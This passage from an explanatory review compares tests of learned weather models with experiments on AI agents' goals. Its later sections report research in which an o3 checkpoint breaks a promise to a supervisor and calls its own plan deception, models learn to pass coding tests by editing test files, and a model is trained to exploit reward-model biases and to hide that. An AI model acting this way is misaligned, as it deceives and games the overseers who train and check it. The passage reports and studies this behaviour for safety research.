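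Selz and Craig tested only one start date, 26 June 2021. But no learned or hybrid model behaved like ICON on every measure, while even ICON's coarsest version, with an 80 km grid, reproduced the main features. After about two days, errors grew at a similar rate in all the models. The learned models therefore reproduce ordinary chaos and lack only the faster growth of very small errors.

### Predicting the past

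A learned model's design doesn't determine whether it predicts forward or backward in time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues swapped the inputs and targets in the training data to train a network to predict yesterday's weather from today's. On ERA5, its predictions of the pressure pattern at an altitude of about 5.5 km stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past. Predictions from an identical network trained in the usual direction stayed useful for 9.1 days into the future.

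Physics makes the first figure surprising. Friction and mixing erase small differences, so running the equations backwards amplifies them. Suppose mixing shrinks a small ripple in temperature tenfold every hour. In reverse, an error of a millionth of a degree grows to a full degree in six hours. For heat conduction, a ripple with wavenumber k decays as

T(t) = T(0) · exp(−κk²t)

where κ measures how fast heat spreads. A ripple half as long decays four times as fast in the exponent, so in reverse the same error would reach a full degree in an hour and a half. Physics-based models run backwards break down for this reason.

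The networks have learned a system that is less irreversible than the atmosphere but still doesn't run equally well in both directions. The gap between 6.5 and 9.1 days is evidence against the simplest form of the idea that a network learns weather as one learns a video, which plays backwards as easily as forwards. The gap was even wider in networks trained on a simplified climate model, and on ERA5 it was generally wider in the tropics, where irreversible processes are stronger.

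### Coarse-graining

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the missing butterfly effect and the successful predictions of the past to coarse-graining, which removes small scales, fast changes or whole variables from the training data. ERA5's grid is too coarse to resolve individual thunderstorms, and a network with a 24-hour step gets no data on what happens between steps.

They tested the idea on Lorenz 96, an artificial system with 8 slow, large variables X and 256 fast, small ones Y. With their settings, each large variable changes according to

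dX_i/dt = X_{i−1}(X_{i+1} − X_{i−2}) − X_i + 20 − Σ_j Y_{i,j}

A network that isn't given Y has to replace the last sum with its typical value for the current X, so it misses the exact effect of the small variables but avoids the errors that would grow quickly in them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained 12 networks with the same design and loss, six to predict the future and six to predict the past. Some had Y as an input and others didn't, they used three step lengths, and the extremes differed sharply.

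| | X only, longest step | X and Y, shortest step |
|---|---|---|
| Error in forecasts of X | Lowest | About 7 times larger |
| Predictions of the past | Skilful | Blow up |
| Growth of tiny errors | At a steady rate, whatever their size | Much faster, and fastest for the smallest |

In the full system, a tiny error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) roughly every 0.2 days. In the network trained on X alone with the longest step, the same growth takes about eight times as long. If those rates lasted for two days, the error would grow about 22,000-fold in the full system and 3.5-fold in the network.

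Pangu-Weather normally combines four networks, each with a different time step, to make a forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested each network alone on real weather. As the step shortened from 24 hours to 1, forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days rather than 9.3, but small errors grew at a rate closer to that in ICON. In the one-hour network, errors grew fastest at small scales and then spread to larger ones, as theory predicts.

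The loss of skill may come from the longer rollout, since a nine-day forecast applies the one-hour network 216 times but the 24-hour network only 9 times. Some of the fast error growth may also be unphysical. It did not track rainfall, it produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and the network can become unstable near the poles. The Lorenz 96 results are more convincing on error growth. Networks trained only on X mostly kept their slow growth even at the shortest step, so short steps alone don't create a butterfly effect.

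Selz and Craig also blame the training data, but for a different reason. Analyses, including reanalyses, contain errors about a thousand times larger than the perturbations in their experiment. A network trained to minimize its average error on such data should give nearly the same forecast for two almost identical starting states. Hassanzadeh and colleagues reply that the butterfly effect was also missing from networks trained on their simplified climate model, whose data contain no analysis errors. Networks trained on squared error did show butterfly-like growth in Lorenz 96 once the data were complete. Coarse-graining is therefore the better-supported cause, although analysis errors could still contribute in models trained on ERA5.

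Blurring is not the whole explanation either. GenCast keeps a fairly realistic energy spectrum but doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect.

### A feature or a fault

If coarse-graining is the cause, a model can forecast better because it is less faithful to the full atmosphere. This looks like an advantage for a weather service. According to earlier work by Selz, Craig and colleagues, the butterfly effect starts to dominate only when errors in the starting state are about a tenth of their present size. Today's larger errors grow in the ordinary way, which learned models reproduce. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the absence of the butterfly effect in learned models harms routine forecasts. Many physics-based models also filter out something real, namely sound waves, which take a lot of computation and hardly affect the weather.

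Omitting small-scale motions can be a fault because, unlike sound waves, they matter a great deal to weather and climate. They include the storms that carry heat and moisture upwards. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether the absence of these motions helps to explain the models' trouble with unprecedented storms, and expect the worst effects in long climate simulations. Even in daily forecasting, small errors may matter more in some situations, such as during heavy thunderstorms over North America, which sometimes precede unusually poor forecasts elsewhere.

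Learned models show their clearest fault when scientists use them to study predictability. Pangu-Weather and Aurora imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely, whereas ICON implies a limit of about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim have used machine learning to argue that the atmosphere is predictable beyond 30 days. Selz and Craig cite this as an alternative view but trust the physics-based models more. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are more cautious, because most of what meteorologists know about the butterfly effect comes from physics-based simulations, which have their own shortcomings.

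Simplifying the mechanism is therefore a defect only for some uses. A network can replace thunderstorms with their average effect as long as that average stays the same for a given large-scale state. If a warmer climate changes that average, a network that learned the old one will be wrong, however well it forecasts today's weather.

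## Experiments that separate a goal from its proxy

To test what a forecast depends on, experimenters change the starting state and compare the model's response with the response expected from physics. No equations give the right response for an agent's goal, so experimenters build situations in which the intended goal and a suspected proxy require different actions. They first did this in simple games, where moving one object was enough to separate them.

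### Moving the coin

In the platform game CoinRun, each randomly generated level contains a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave their agent a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers tested the agent with the coin at a random reachable spot, it generally ran past the coin.

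An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some of them, so its raw score can be mistaken for partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained this way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent did almost as well, at 55.50%, and the trained agent did not seek out the coin.

Making the coin invisible gives a cleaner comparison. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the coin experiment with ten training runs and tested each agent on 1,000 levels. The agents earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see the coin, so they had probably collected their coins by accident. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on their agent.

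The agent might have learned to run to the wall rather than to run right, because both proxies fit the training levels, where the coin lay beside a wall. To distinguish between them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went through and kept running right.

The agent also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward to expect from each situation and guides the training of the part that acts. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The critic and the acting part had thus learned different proxies. A tester who relied on the critic's estimates would have wrongly predicted how the agent behaved at the permeable wall.

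Another of their games shows how a proxy can arise. The agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a failure only if the developers wanted it to pursue the shape rather than the colour, and both goals were consistent with the training levels.

In the other game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Collecting keys, which was only a means of opening chests, had become a proxy for that goal.

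### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

An agent that breaks down in new conditions also scores badly. To separate the two failures, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Either the agent was pursuing some goal R, or it was a "device" that followed some fixed rule d without a goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the probability of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. The agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward but p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

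One test of this method used simulated agents on a small grid. The first agent walked to the place where the goal had been in training. The negative logarithm of its path's probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the path was about eight million times more likely under the goal explanation. Another agent had memorized a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The calculation gave only a 7% chance that it had a goal. The method sums over every possible goal and rule, so it quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

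Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new conditions. They provisionally count it as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would be enough to make it pursue that goal.

In the clearest example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. During training, a partner that knew the order often accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow the partner. The experimenters then substituted a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed, steering skilfully around obstacles while losing reward, and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem. When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward.

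Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it would arise by default. The follower was an exception, because its developers had built it for a different purpose.

### Training where the goals conflict

An obvious remedy is to include training situations where the goal and the proxy conflict. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues scattered coins over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and their agents then found coins anywhere. Other games needed more variety. In a maze where the cheese had always been in the top right corner, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

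Abdel Sadek and colleagues wanted a training method that finds the conflicts by itself. In place of the average reward, which can let through a mouse that always heads for the corner, they used regret, the reward that an agent misses in a given level:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's way of choosing actions, and V is its expected reward. An adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those levels to reduce it. This is called minimax regret because the agent minimizes its maximum regret. A corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner, but a lot when it is elsewhere, so the adversary will keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, even if they were rare at the start.

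If the agent can see the whole level, an ideal agent has zero regret in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training stops within 0.01 of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most 0.01 for any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the mix it later encounters in use. Ordinary training with the same tolerance does not guarantee this.

In practice, an adversary has to find the right levels and estimate the regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial methods in three maze games, varying the share of training levels in which the goals conflicted.

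| Game | Proxy | Share of conflicting levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than needed | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |

In the corner game, all the adversarial methods succeeded when 1% of levels were conflicting. The best one edited levels to make new ones and used the exact maximum reward for each level. It succeeded at every share above zero that the team tested, down to one level in 100,000. When there were no conflicting levels, it succeeded only if its edits could create some.

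The exact maximum reward is available only because these mazes are small enough for a computer to solve. When the same adversary had to estimate the maximum from the agent's best score, training with it worked less well than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

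To check that agents given ordinary training had failed because they learned the wrong goal, the team also scored them on the proxy, which had never earned them reward in training. The agents did well in ordinary levels. In levels where the goal and the proxy conflicted, they scored low on the intended goal and high on the proxy, whereas agents that could no longer act competently would have scored low on both.

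### When the proxy is the grader

Minimax regret doesn't require anyone to know the proxy in advance, but it needs a reward that stays correct when the goal and its proxy conflict. Language models can have a proxy that undermines this requirement. Developers train them with a grader, which scores their outputs, for example by running tests on the code they write. A model might aim for the grader's approval instead of what the developers intend.

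A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for the grader's approval behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. When the grader makes a mistake, the approval-seeking model scores higher. If that model predicts the grader perfectly, its regret, measured by the grader's scores, is zero in every situation. An adversary that searches for high regret will therefore find nothing to correct, and more varied training won't help either.

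The tester also can't move the grader as the experimenters moved the coin. But a reward-seeking model acts on what it believes the grader rewards, so *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes that belief. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that wants it for another reason, such as to avoid being changed by further training.

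### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The experiment has four steps.

1. The researchers describe two fictional worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.
2. A language model expands each description into thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers.
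3. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set of documents, by having it predict the next piece of text.
4. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

If R is the fraction of attempts in which a copy shows some behaviour, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants it, leadership does not) − R(leadership wants it, grader does not)

A positive gap means the model favors what the grader wants. The documents describe what each party wants but never how an AI model behaves, because a model could imitate descriptions of AI behavior.

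If a model learns only that the grader likes a certain coding style, it may conclude that users like it too and adopt the style to please them. This happened in early trials, when one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional European law about coding style and reasoned that the leadership would want to comply. Adding a party with the opposite preference to the grader's rules out that explanation for the model's choice of style.

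Højmark and colleagues chose not to state the grader's preference in the prompt, although that would have been far easier. The beliefs they wanted the model to hold are false and often odd, such as a company rule from OpenAI's leadership about how to write loops, so a model would probably not believe them in a prompt. A capable model might also recognize such a statement as a test and do whatever it thinks the evaluator wants.

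In the main task, the model has to finish some code with a file-editing tool that requires administrator rights. To get the rights, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then complete the task only by breaking its promise. The researchers ran this on an early and a late checkpoint (a saved version) of OpenAI's o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table compares the results with what three simple kinds of model would do.

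| How often the model breaks its promise | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that seeks the grader's approval | Often | Rarely | Positive |
| A model that follows the leadership | Rarely | Often | Negative |
| A model that always keeps promises | Rarely | Rarely | Near zero |
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% | +16 points |
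| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% | +78 points |

The late checkpoint behaved much like a model that seeks the grader's approval. The change in belief multiplied its odds of breaking the promise by 68, and the early checkpoint's by 2.1. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so random variation would rarely produce a gap above 8 points. The early checkpoint therefore probably sought the grader's approval to some extent as well.

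In one attempt, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, called its own plan a deception, and carried it out. In a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

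### Coding style and exploited tests

To measure reward-seeking more broadly, Højmark and colleagues used three choices of coding style that have no right answer. A program can build a list with a loop or a comprehension (a compact expression), use single or double quotation marks, and handle errors or stop when one occurs. They set four authorities against one another in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They included European law as a control because it should matter least to a model writing code. With six pairs, three choices and two directions, each checkpoint needed 36 trained copies.

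A rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so they measured the gap in log-odds:

Δ = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

R₁ is the rate of the behaviour when the grader wants it, and R₂ is the rate when the other authority wants it. On this scale, the gap in promise-breaking is 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.75 for the early one.

Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints against every authority it was compared with. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, although the one between users and European law probably also grew. The grader's gains varied across tests, and in one that mixed coding with ethical dilemmas, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that it had gained on users.

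They also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks scored by automatic tests. Both had learned to pass by editing the test files. One was based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. On short Python problems, the original gpt-oss-120b used comprehensions 33 percentage points more often when the grader favored them than when the opposing authority did, averaged over the three opponents. After Redwood's training, the difference was 86 points.

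The same comparison for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, gave 2 points before the training and 15 after. Redwood's researchers had the impression that Kimi learned reward-seeking more slowly than gpt-oss-120b, which fits the smaller rise. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had probably learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

### How far to trust the gap

A measure of a model's goals needs checking on models whose goals are known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps for each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. For example, the grader-pleasing version followed the grader's preference over users' by 81 points in its use of comprehensions.

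On the three other coding tests, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, because the original model already favoured the grader and training moved the gap towards users in all four tests. That explanation is plausible, but it means that the sign of one model's gap is less reliable evidence than the change in the gap between two related models. The three versions also learned their goals from a fairly small set of examples, so their preferences may be shallower than those formed in a long training run.

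A small gap can also mean that the model didn't recall the planted belief during the task. All the o3 checkpoints could recall the beliefs when asked directly, but the late one mentioned them more often while coding. In the longest stretches of reasoning on ten of the tests, it did so about 11% of the time, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. This is another form of the competence problem, since a model can't act on a preference it doesn't recall.

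The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only attempts in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. They still estimated the probability of a rise to be at least 99.7% for each pairing with the grader. But the filter left little data, because in the same ten tests it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts, and in some tests it kept none.

Neither the 40% nor the 24% rate of promise-breaking shows how often the original checkpoint would lie. Before training on any documents, that early checkpoint broke its promise far more often than either copy did. The researchers suspect that both sets of documents made the model more honest overall by drawing attention to honesty. Comparing the two copies removes any effect they share.

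In the late checkpoint, the 87% was close to the original rate. Nearly all of the gap came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty, and that copy mostly kept its promises. One explanation is that the late checkpoint already acted as if the grader rewarded completion, so documents saying so changed little.

Each reported rate also comes from a single trained copy of the model. When the researchers trained a smaller model five times on overlapping samples of documents, the rates stayed within 6 points of each other. Different documents might produce a wider spread. A 6-point spread hardly matters for a gap of 78 points, but it matters more for a gap of 16.

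The evidence for a rise during training comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues did not check for this by comparing the original and retrained models on a broad set of unrelated prompts.

### Comparison with the weather tests

The table compares the belief experiment with two closely similar tests of weather models. One gave Pangu-Weather a low-pressure system without its winds, and the other compared networks' sensitivities with those from an adjoint in a simulated layer of heated fluid.

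| | Low without its winds | Sensitivity test | Contrastive belief experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changes | The height of a pressure surface in one region | Each input, very slightly | Beliefs about what the grader and another authority want |
| What stays fixed | The network and the rest of the average atmosphere | The network and all other inputs | The task and the prompt, but not the network's parameters |
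| What supplies the expected answer | The theory of how wind adjusts to pressure | The simulation's adjoint | The definitions of the two goals |
| How precise that answer is | Direction and rough timing | A number for every input | Only the sign of the gap |

A weather researcher enters new numbers and knows exactly what has changed. To change a language model's belief, an experimenter has to train the model and then question it to find out whether the belief took hold. The change also completely reverses what the grader wants, so the gap measures the response to one large change rather than a gradient.

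Both the wind experiment and the belief experiment subtract a change that would have happened anyway. Hakim and Masanam subtracted Pangu-Weather's drift, which they measured on the same network. The belief experiment subtracts one retrained network's behaviour from another's, which works only if the two networks differ only in the intended beliefs. To make this more likely, Højmark and colleagues matched the number and length of the documents about each authority in the coding-style experiments.

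A sensitivity test gives a separate value for each input, whereas the belief experiment always changes two beliefs together. Suppose the grader's preference moves the log-odds of a behaviour up or down by w_G, and the leadership's preference moves them by w_L. The gap is then

Δ = (w_G − w_L) − (−w_G + w_L) = 2(w_G − w_L)

For promise-breaking, w_G exceeds w_L by about 2.1 in the late checkpoint and 0.4 in the early one. The gap doesn't determine either weight, so a model with a gap of zero could be ignoring both authorities or weighting them equally. The stricter invariance condition requires behaviour to stay the same when only the proxy changes.

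Training two more copies of the model would separate the weight given to one authority's preference from the weight given to the other's. Both authorities would want the behaviour in one copy, and neither would in the other. The four copies would cover every combination, like the four arrangements of coin and door in the corridor. The documents would still describe both preferences, so the model would not have to infer one from the other. The design would require training twice as many copies.

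The wind experiment also had a built-in control, since distant regions should not respond until a signal could have reached them. In the belief experiment, the pairs of authorities without the grader are a similar control. If training had made o3 more responsive to authorities in general, the gaps between users, the leadership and European law should have widened along with the gaps involving the grader. They changed comparatively little, so the rise is probably specific to the grader.

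## What internal features show

Højmark and colleagues inferred o3's goal from its behavior. Researchers can also examine the numbers a network calculates on the way to its answer. Anyone who runs the network can read these numbers, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

A feature found inside a network can support three different claims. The first is that the network represents a concept, such as the coin's position in the coin game, meaning that something inside the network varies with it. The second is that this representation affects what the network does, and the third is that the system pursues the coin. An agent could represent the coin's position and ignore it, or use it only to judge how far away the right-hand end is.

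### Sparse autoencoders

GraphCast works on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe and processes the weather in 16 layers. At each point, every layer produces 512 numbers, called neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Suppose one neuron responds to cyclones and sea ice, and another to cyclones and deserts. Neither neuron alone identifies a cyclone. If both read 3, the cause could be a cyclone of strength 3, or sea ice and desert, each of strength 3, in the same place. The cyclone is the simpler explanation because it needs one concept instead of two.

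A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that automates this preference for few concepts. It rewrites a point's 512 numbers as a mixture of a few learned patterns, called features:

α = TopK( W_enc (v − b) )

v̂ = W_dec α + b

Here v is the list of 512 numbers, and α gives the strengths of 4,096 possible features. TopK keeps the 32 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offset b until the reconstruction v̂ is close to v. Training uses no information about what any feature means, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

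### Cyclones, seasons and the daily cycle

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of GraphCast's eighth layer over 40 years of ERA5 data. To find features for cyclones, they used hand-marked maps of cyclones from 2019 to 2021. For each feature, they fitted a simple rule that predicts from the feature's strength whether a mesh point lies inside a cyclone.

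They scored the rules by F1, which combines the share of flagged points that lie in a cyclone with the share of cyclone points that the rule finds. The best feature, number 3243, scored 0.48, while the best single neuron scored 0.01. A rule would score 0.48 if 48% of its flags were correct and it found 48% of the cyclone points. Only about one point in 10,000 lies in a cyclone, so the feature does far better than guessing.

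To look for seasonal and daily cycles, MacMillan and Ouellette tracked each feature's global average strength over time. These averages tended to repeat every half day, day, half year and year. One feature rose and fell with the extent of Arctic sea ice and another with Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. The researchers caution that the match with sea ice is only a correlation. A feature that followed the polar seasons would show much the same pattern.

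They also trained an autoencoder on a GraphCast with random parameters. Its features had daily and seasonal cycles too. These cycles are therefore present in the weather data that pass through the network, so finding them is not evidence that the network learned them. The trained network's features looked more like weather patterns, while the untrained network's mostly marked fixed regions, but the researchers made this comparison by eye.

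The "cyclone feature" isn't a fixed part of GraphCast either. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer from different random starts and compared their features with 205 cyclones. The best feature's typical F1 ranged from 0.35 to 0.51, and the exact features changed each time. In the autoencoder they examined most closely, information about a cyclone's position was spread over the equivalent of about 18 features, and information about its intensity over about 700. The overall arrangement recurred, so it is safer to report than any single feature.

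The findings above concern what the model represents. To test whether a feature also influences the forecast, MacMillan and Ouellette multiplied the strength of feature 3243 by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a forecast of Hurricane Ida. The storm grew weaker or stronger with the feature, and the largest increase produced a runaway, unphysical storm. With smaller changes, Ida kept roughly its usual track, and its winds stayed close to gradient wind balance. MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether the balance comes from the feature itself or from later layers correcting the disturbance.

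### Removing features from GraphCast

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (November 2026), Gu and Last tested whether the features that matter most to a forecast are the ones with a physical meaning. They began with features that seemed tied to GraphCast's mesh. They rotated the whole atmosphere around the Earth's axis, by 90° for example, and checked whether each feature moved with the weather. Six features stayed on the same mesh points at every angle they tried.

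Setting one of these mesh features to zero raised the error in two-day forecasts of the 500 hPa height by 1.50 m, or 19%. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but followed the land had almost no effect. A feature can therefore substantially affect forecast accuracy without corresponding to anything in the atmosphere, though many of the other mesh features had smaller effects.

This doesn't make the feature a shortcut, because the network may need to track which mesh points have long-range connections, much as a physics-based model needs the coordinates of its grid. Some of the added error may also come from the removal itself, because the later layers normally never receive a state without this feature.

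Gu and Last then turned to two features with physical associations. One responds where the air is rising strongly, a sign of convection, and the other where low-level winds have strong vorticity, or spin. They changed each feature's strength f near a storm according to

f′ = f + (a − 1) · max(f − f_normal, 0)

where f_normal is the feature's usual strength at that place and season without a storm, and a sets the size of the change. If f is 10 and f_normal is 2, then a = 0 returns the feature to 2, a = 1 leaves it at 10, and a = 2 raises it to 18.

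For seven cyclones that had intensified rapidly, suppressing the convection feature (a = 0) removed a median of 2.5 hPa from the forecast fall in central pressure, and suppressing the vorticity feature removed 3.0 hPa. Suppressing the control features removed less than 0.1 hPa.

The control features were three real features that have no physical association with the storm but are active about as often around the globe as the convection features, to within 15%. They were meant to test whether disturbing any comparably active feature would weaken a storm. Inside the storms, however, they reached only about 2% of the convection features' strength. The formula changes a feature in proportion to its excess strength, so suppressing them changed very little there. The control therefore shows that the effect is specific to features active in the storm, but not that it is specific to convection or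 vorticity.

A control that disturbs the storm as much as the real intervention does would be more informative. Gu and Last built one by shifting the network's activity in random directions, matching the size of the intervention at each mesh point. They ran it only for a group of three convection features, so the 2.5 and 3.0 hPa results rely on the weaker control.

### Amplifying features, with and without hindsight

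GraphCast usually makes rapidly intensifying cyclones too weak, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the two features. They used five strengths above normal and measured the error in central pressure against ERA5. With the best strength for each storm, amplifying the convection feature cut the error by a median of 51%. But a forecaster doesn't know the best strength in advance, so Gu and Last also chose each storm's strength from the results for the other six.

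| Error in central pressure, hPa | Ida | Haishen | Haiyan | Median of all seven storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 8.87 | 4.87 | 1.81 | 6.40 |
| Convection feature, best strength in hindsight | 2.59 | 2.37 | 1.23 | 2.37 |
| Convection feature, strength chosen from other storms | 7.43 | 12.88 | 7.54 | 7.43 |
| Vorticity feature, strength chosen from other storms | 2.54 | 3.90 | 1.47 | 2.54 |
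| Average error of the other storms added to the forecast | 3.96 | 2.70 | 1.98 | 2.28 |

When the strength was chosen without hindsight, amplifying the convection feature gave a larger median error than the unmodified forecast. The strength that suited most storms made Haishen and Haiyan far too deep. The 51% was bound to look good because choosing in hindsight always allows keeping the unmodified forecast.

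The vorticity feature did much better, since the same amplification strength worked for every storm. The simple correction in the last row also did much better, although it uses nothing from inside the network. It only adds the forecast's average error on other storms to the predicted pressure. GraphCast's storms were all too weak, so almost anything that deepens them by a suitable amount will reduce the error. A better forecast is therefore poor evidence that the amplified feature represents the physical process it is labeled with. ERA5 also makes these storms more than 40 hPa too weak, so a forecast that matches it perfectly would still be far from the real hurricane.

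### Similar representations in different models

*The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) reports that different learned models represent the atmosphere similarly, despite differences in design and size. It suggests that the models may be solving physical equations, though not necessarily the ones that physics-based models use. The similarity alone may not be enough to show that the models have all found the real mechanism.

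The numbers inside two networks can't be compared directly, because neuron 7 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 7 in the other. Craig and colleagues instead take a given mesh point, find the points with the most similar internal activity in each network, and measure how closely the two sets match. If the same ten points are most similar to a point off Ireland in both GraphCast and Aurora, the two networks are highly aligned there.

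Craig and colleagues presented preliminary results for January 2020 in a talk. Versions of GraphCast scored about 0.95 on this measure against one another, while GraphCast and Aurora scored about 0.5 in the winter hemisphere's middle latitudes and 0.8 in the tropics. For comparison, Craig and colleagues cite scores of 0.06 to 0.22 between language and vision networks. Errors in five-day forecasts are also more closely correlated among learned models than between learned and physics-based models.

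Shared training data could also explain these results. Both networks learned from ERA5, so they would share any quirk in it and any shortcut that works on it. Their shared task could contribute too. Craig and colleagues compared the last processing layer, which each network decodes almost directly into a forecast, and two accurate forecasts of the same weather are bound to be alike. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) draws a general distinction between similarity of two networks' encodings and agreement between an encoding and physics.

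Researchers could test how much the similarity means by comparing the versions of FourCastNet from the withheld-storm experiment, some of which could forecast a Category 5 storm and some of which couldn't. If the two kinds were as closely aligned as two versions of GraphCast, that would show that high alignment doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism. Researchers could also compare networks trained on ERA5 with networks trained on the output of an unrelated climate model.

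*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) translates the intermediate layers of three models back into physical variables. The models shared some aspects of how the forecast develops from layer to layer, while other aspects depended on each model's design.

### A hidden objective

The best-known attempt to find a goal inside a language model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it.

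The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The model was first trained on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate or to answers that recommend films. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it did so.

Three of the four teams found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, probing prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only converse with the model, and failed. Deeper access helped, but it is unclear how much of the help came from the network's internals, because the successful teams could also search the documents that described the biases. If a goal arose by accident, there would be no such documents to find.

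The best evidence that the model had an objective, and not just dozens of separate habits, came from its behaviour. Marks and colleagues left five biases out of the later training, so the model had read about them but never practised exploiting them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated this design with Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Practice on 46 biases also made their model exploit the other five, which would not have happened if it had learned only separate habits.

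Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama. One feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by adding a needless decimal place. It was also active on the documents about the biases. This suggests that behaviours that look unrelated share a representation. But in the original Llama, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers also knew the objective when they searched for the feature, and they aren't sure it would have helped a team that didn't.

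### Audits in 2026

Four teams and one model are too few for general conclusions, so later work replaced the teams with AI agents and planted many more behaviours. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool used another model to write many varied texts for the tested model to continue, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall.

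Sometimes the agent had evidence it couldn't use. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The effect of internal tools also depended on how the behaviour was planted. They helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but on average they made the agent do worse on the models trained most strongly not to confess.

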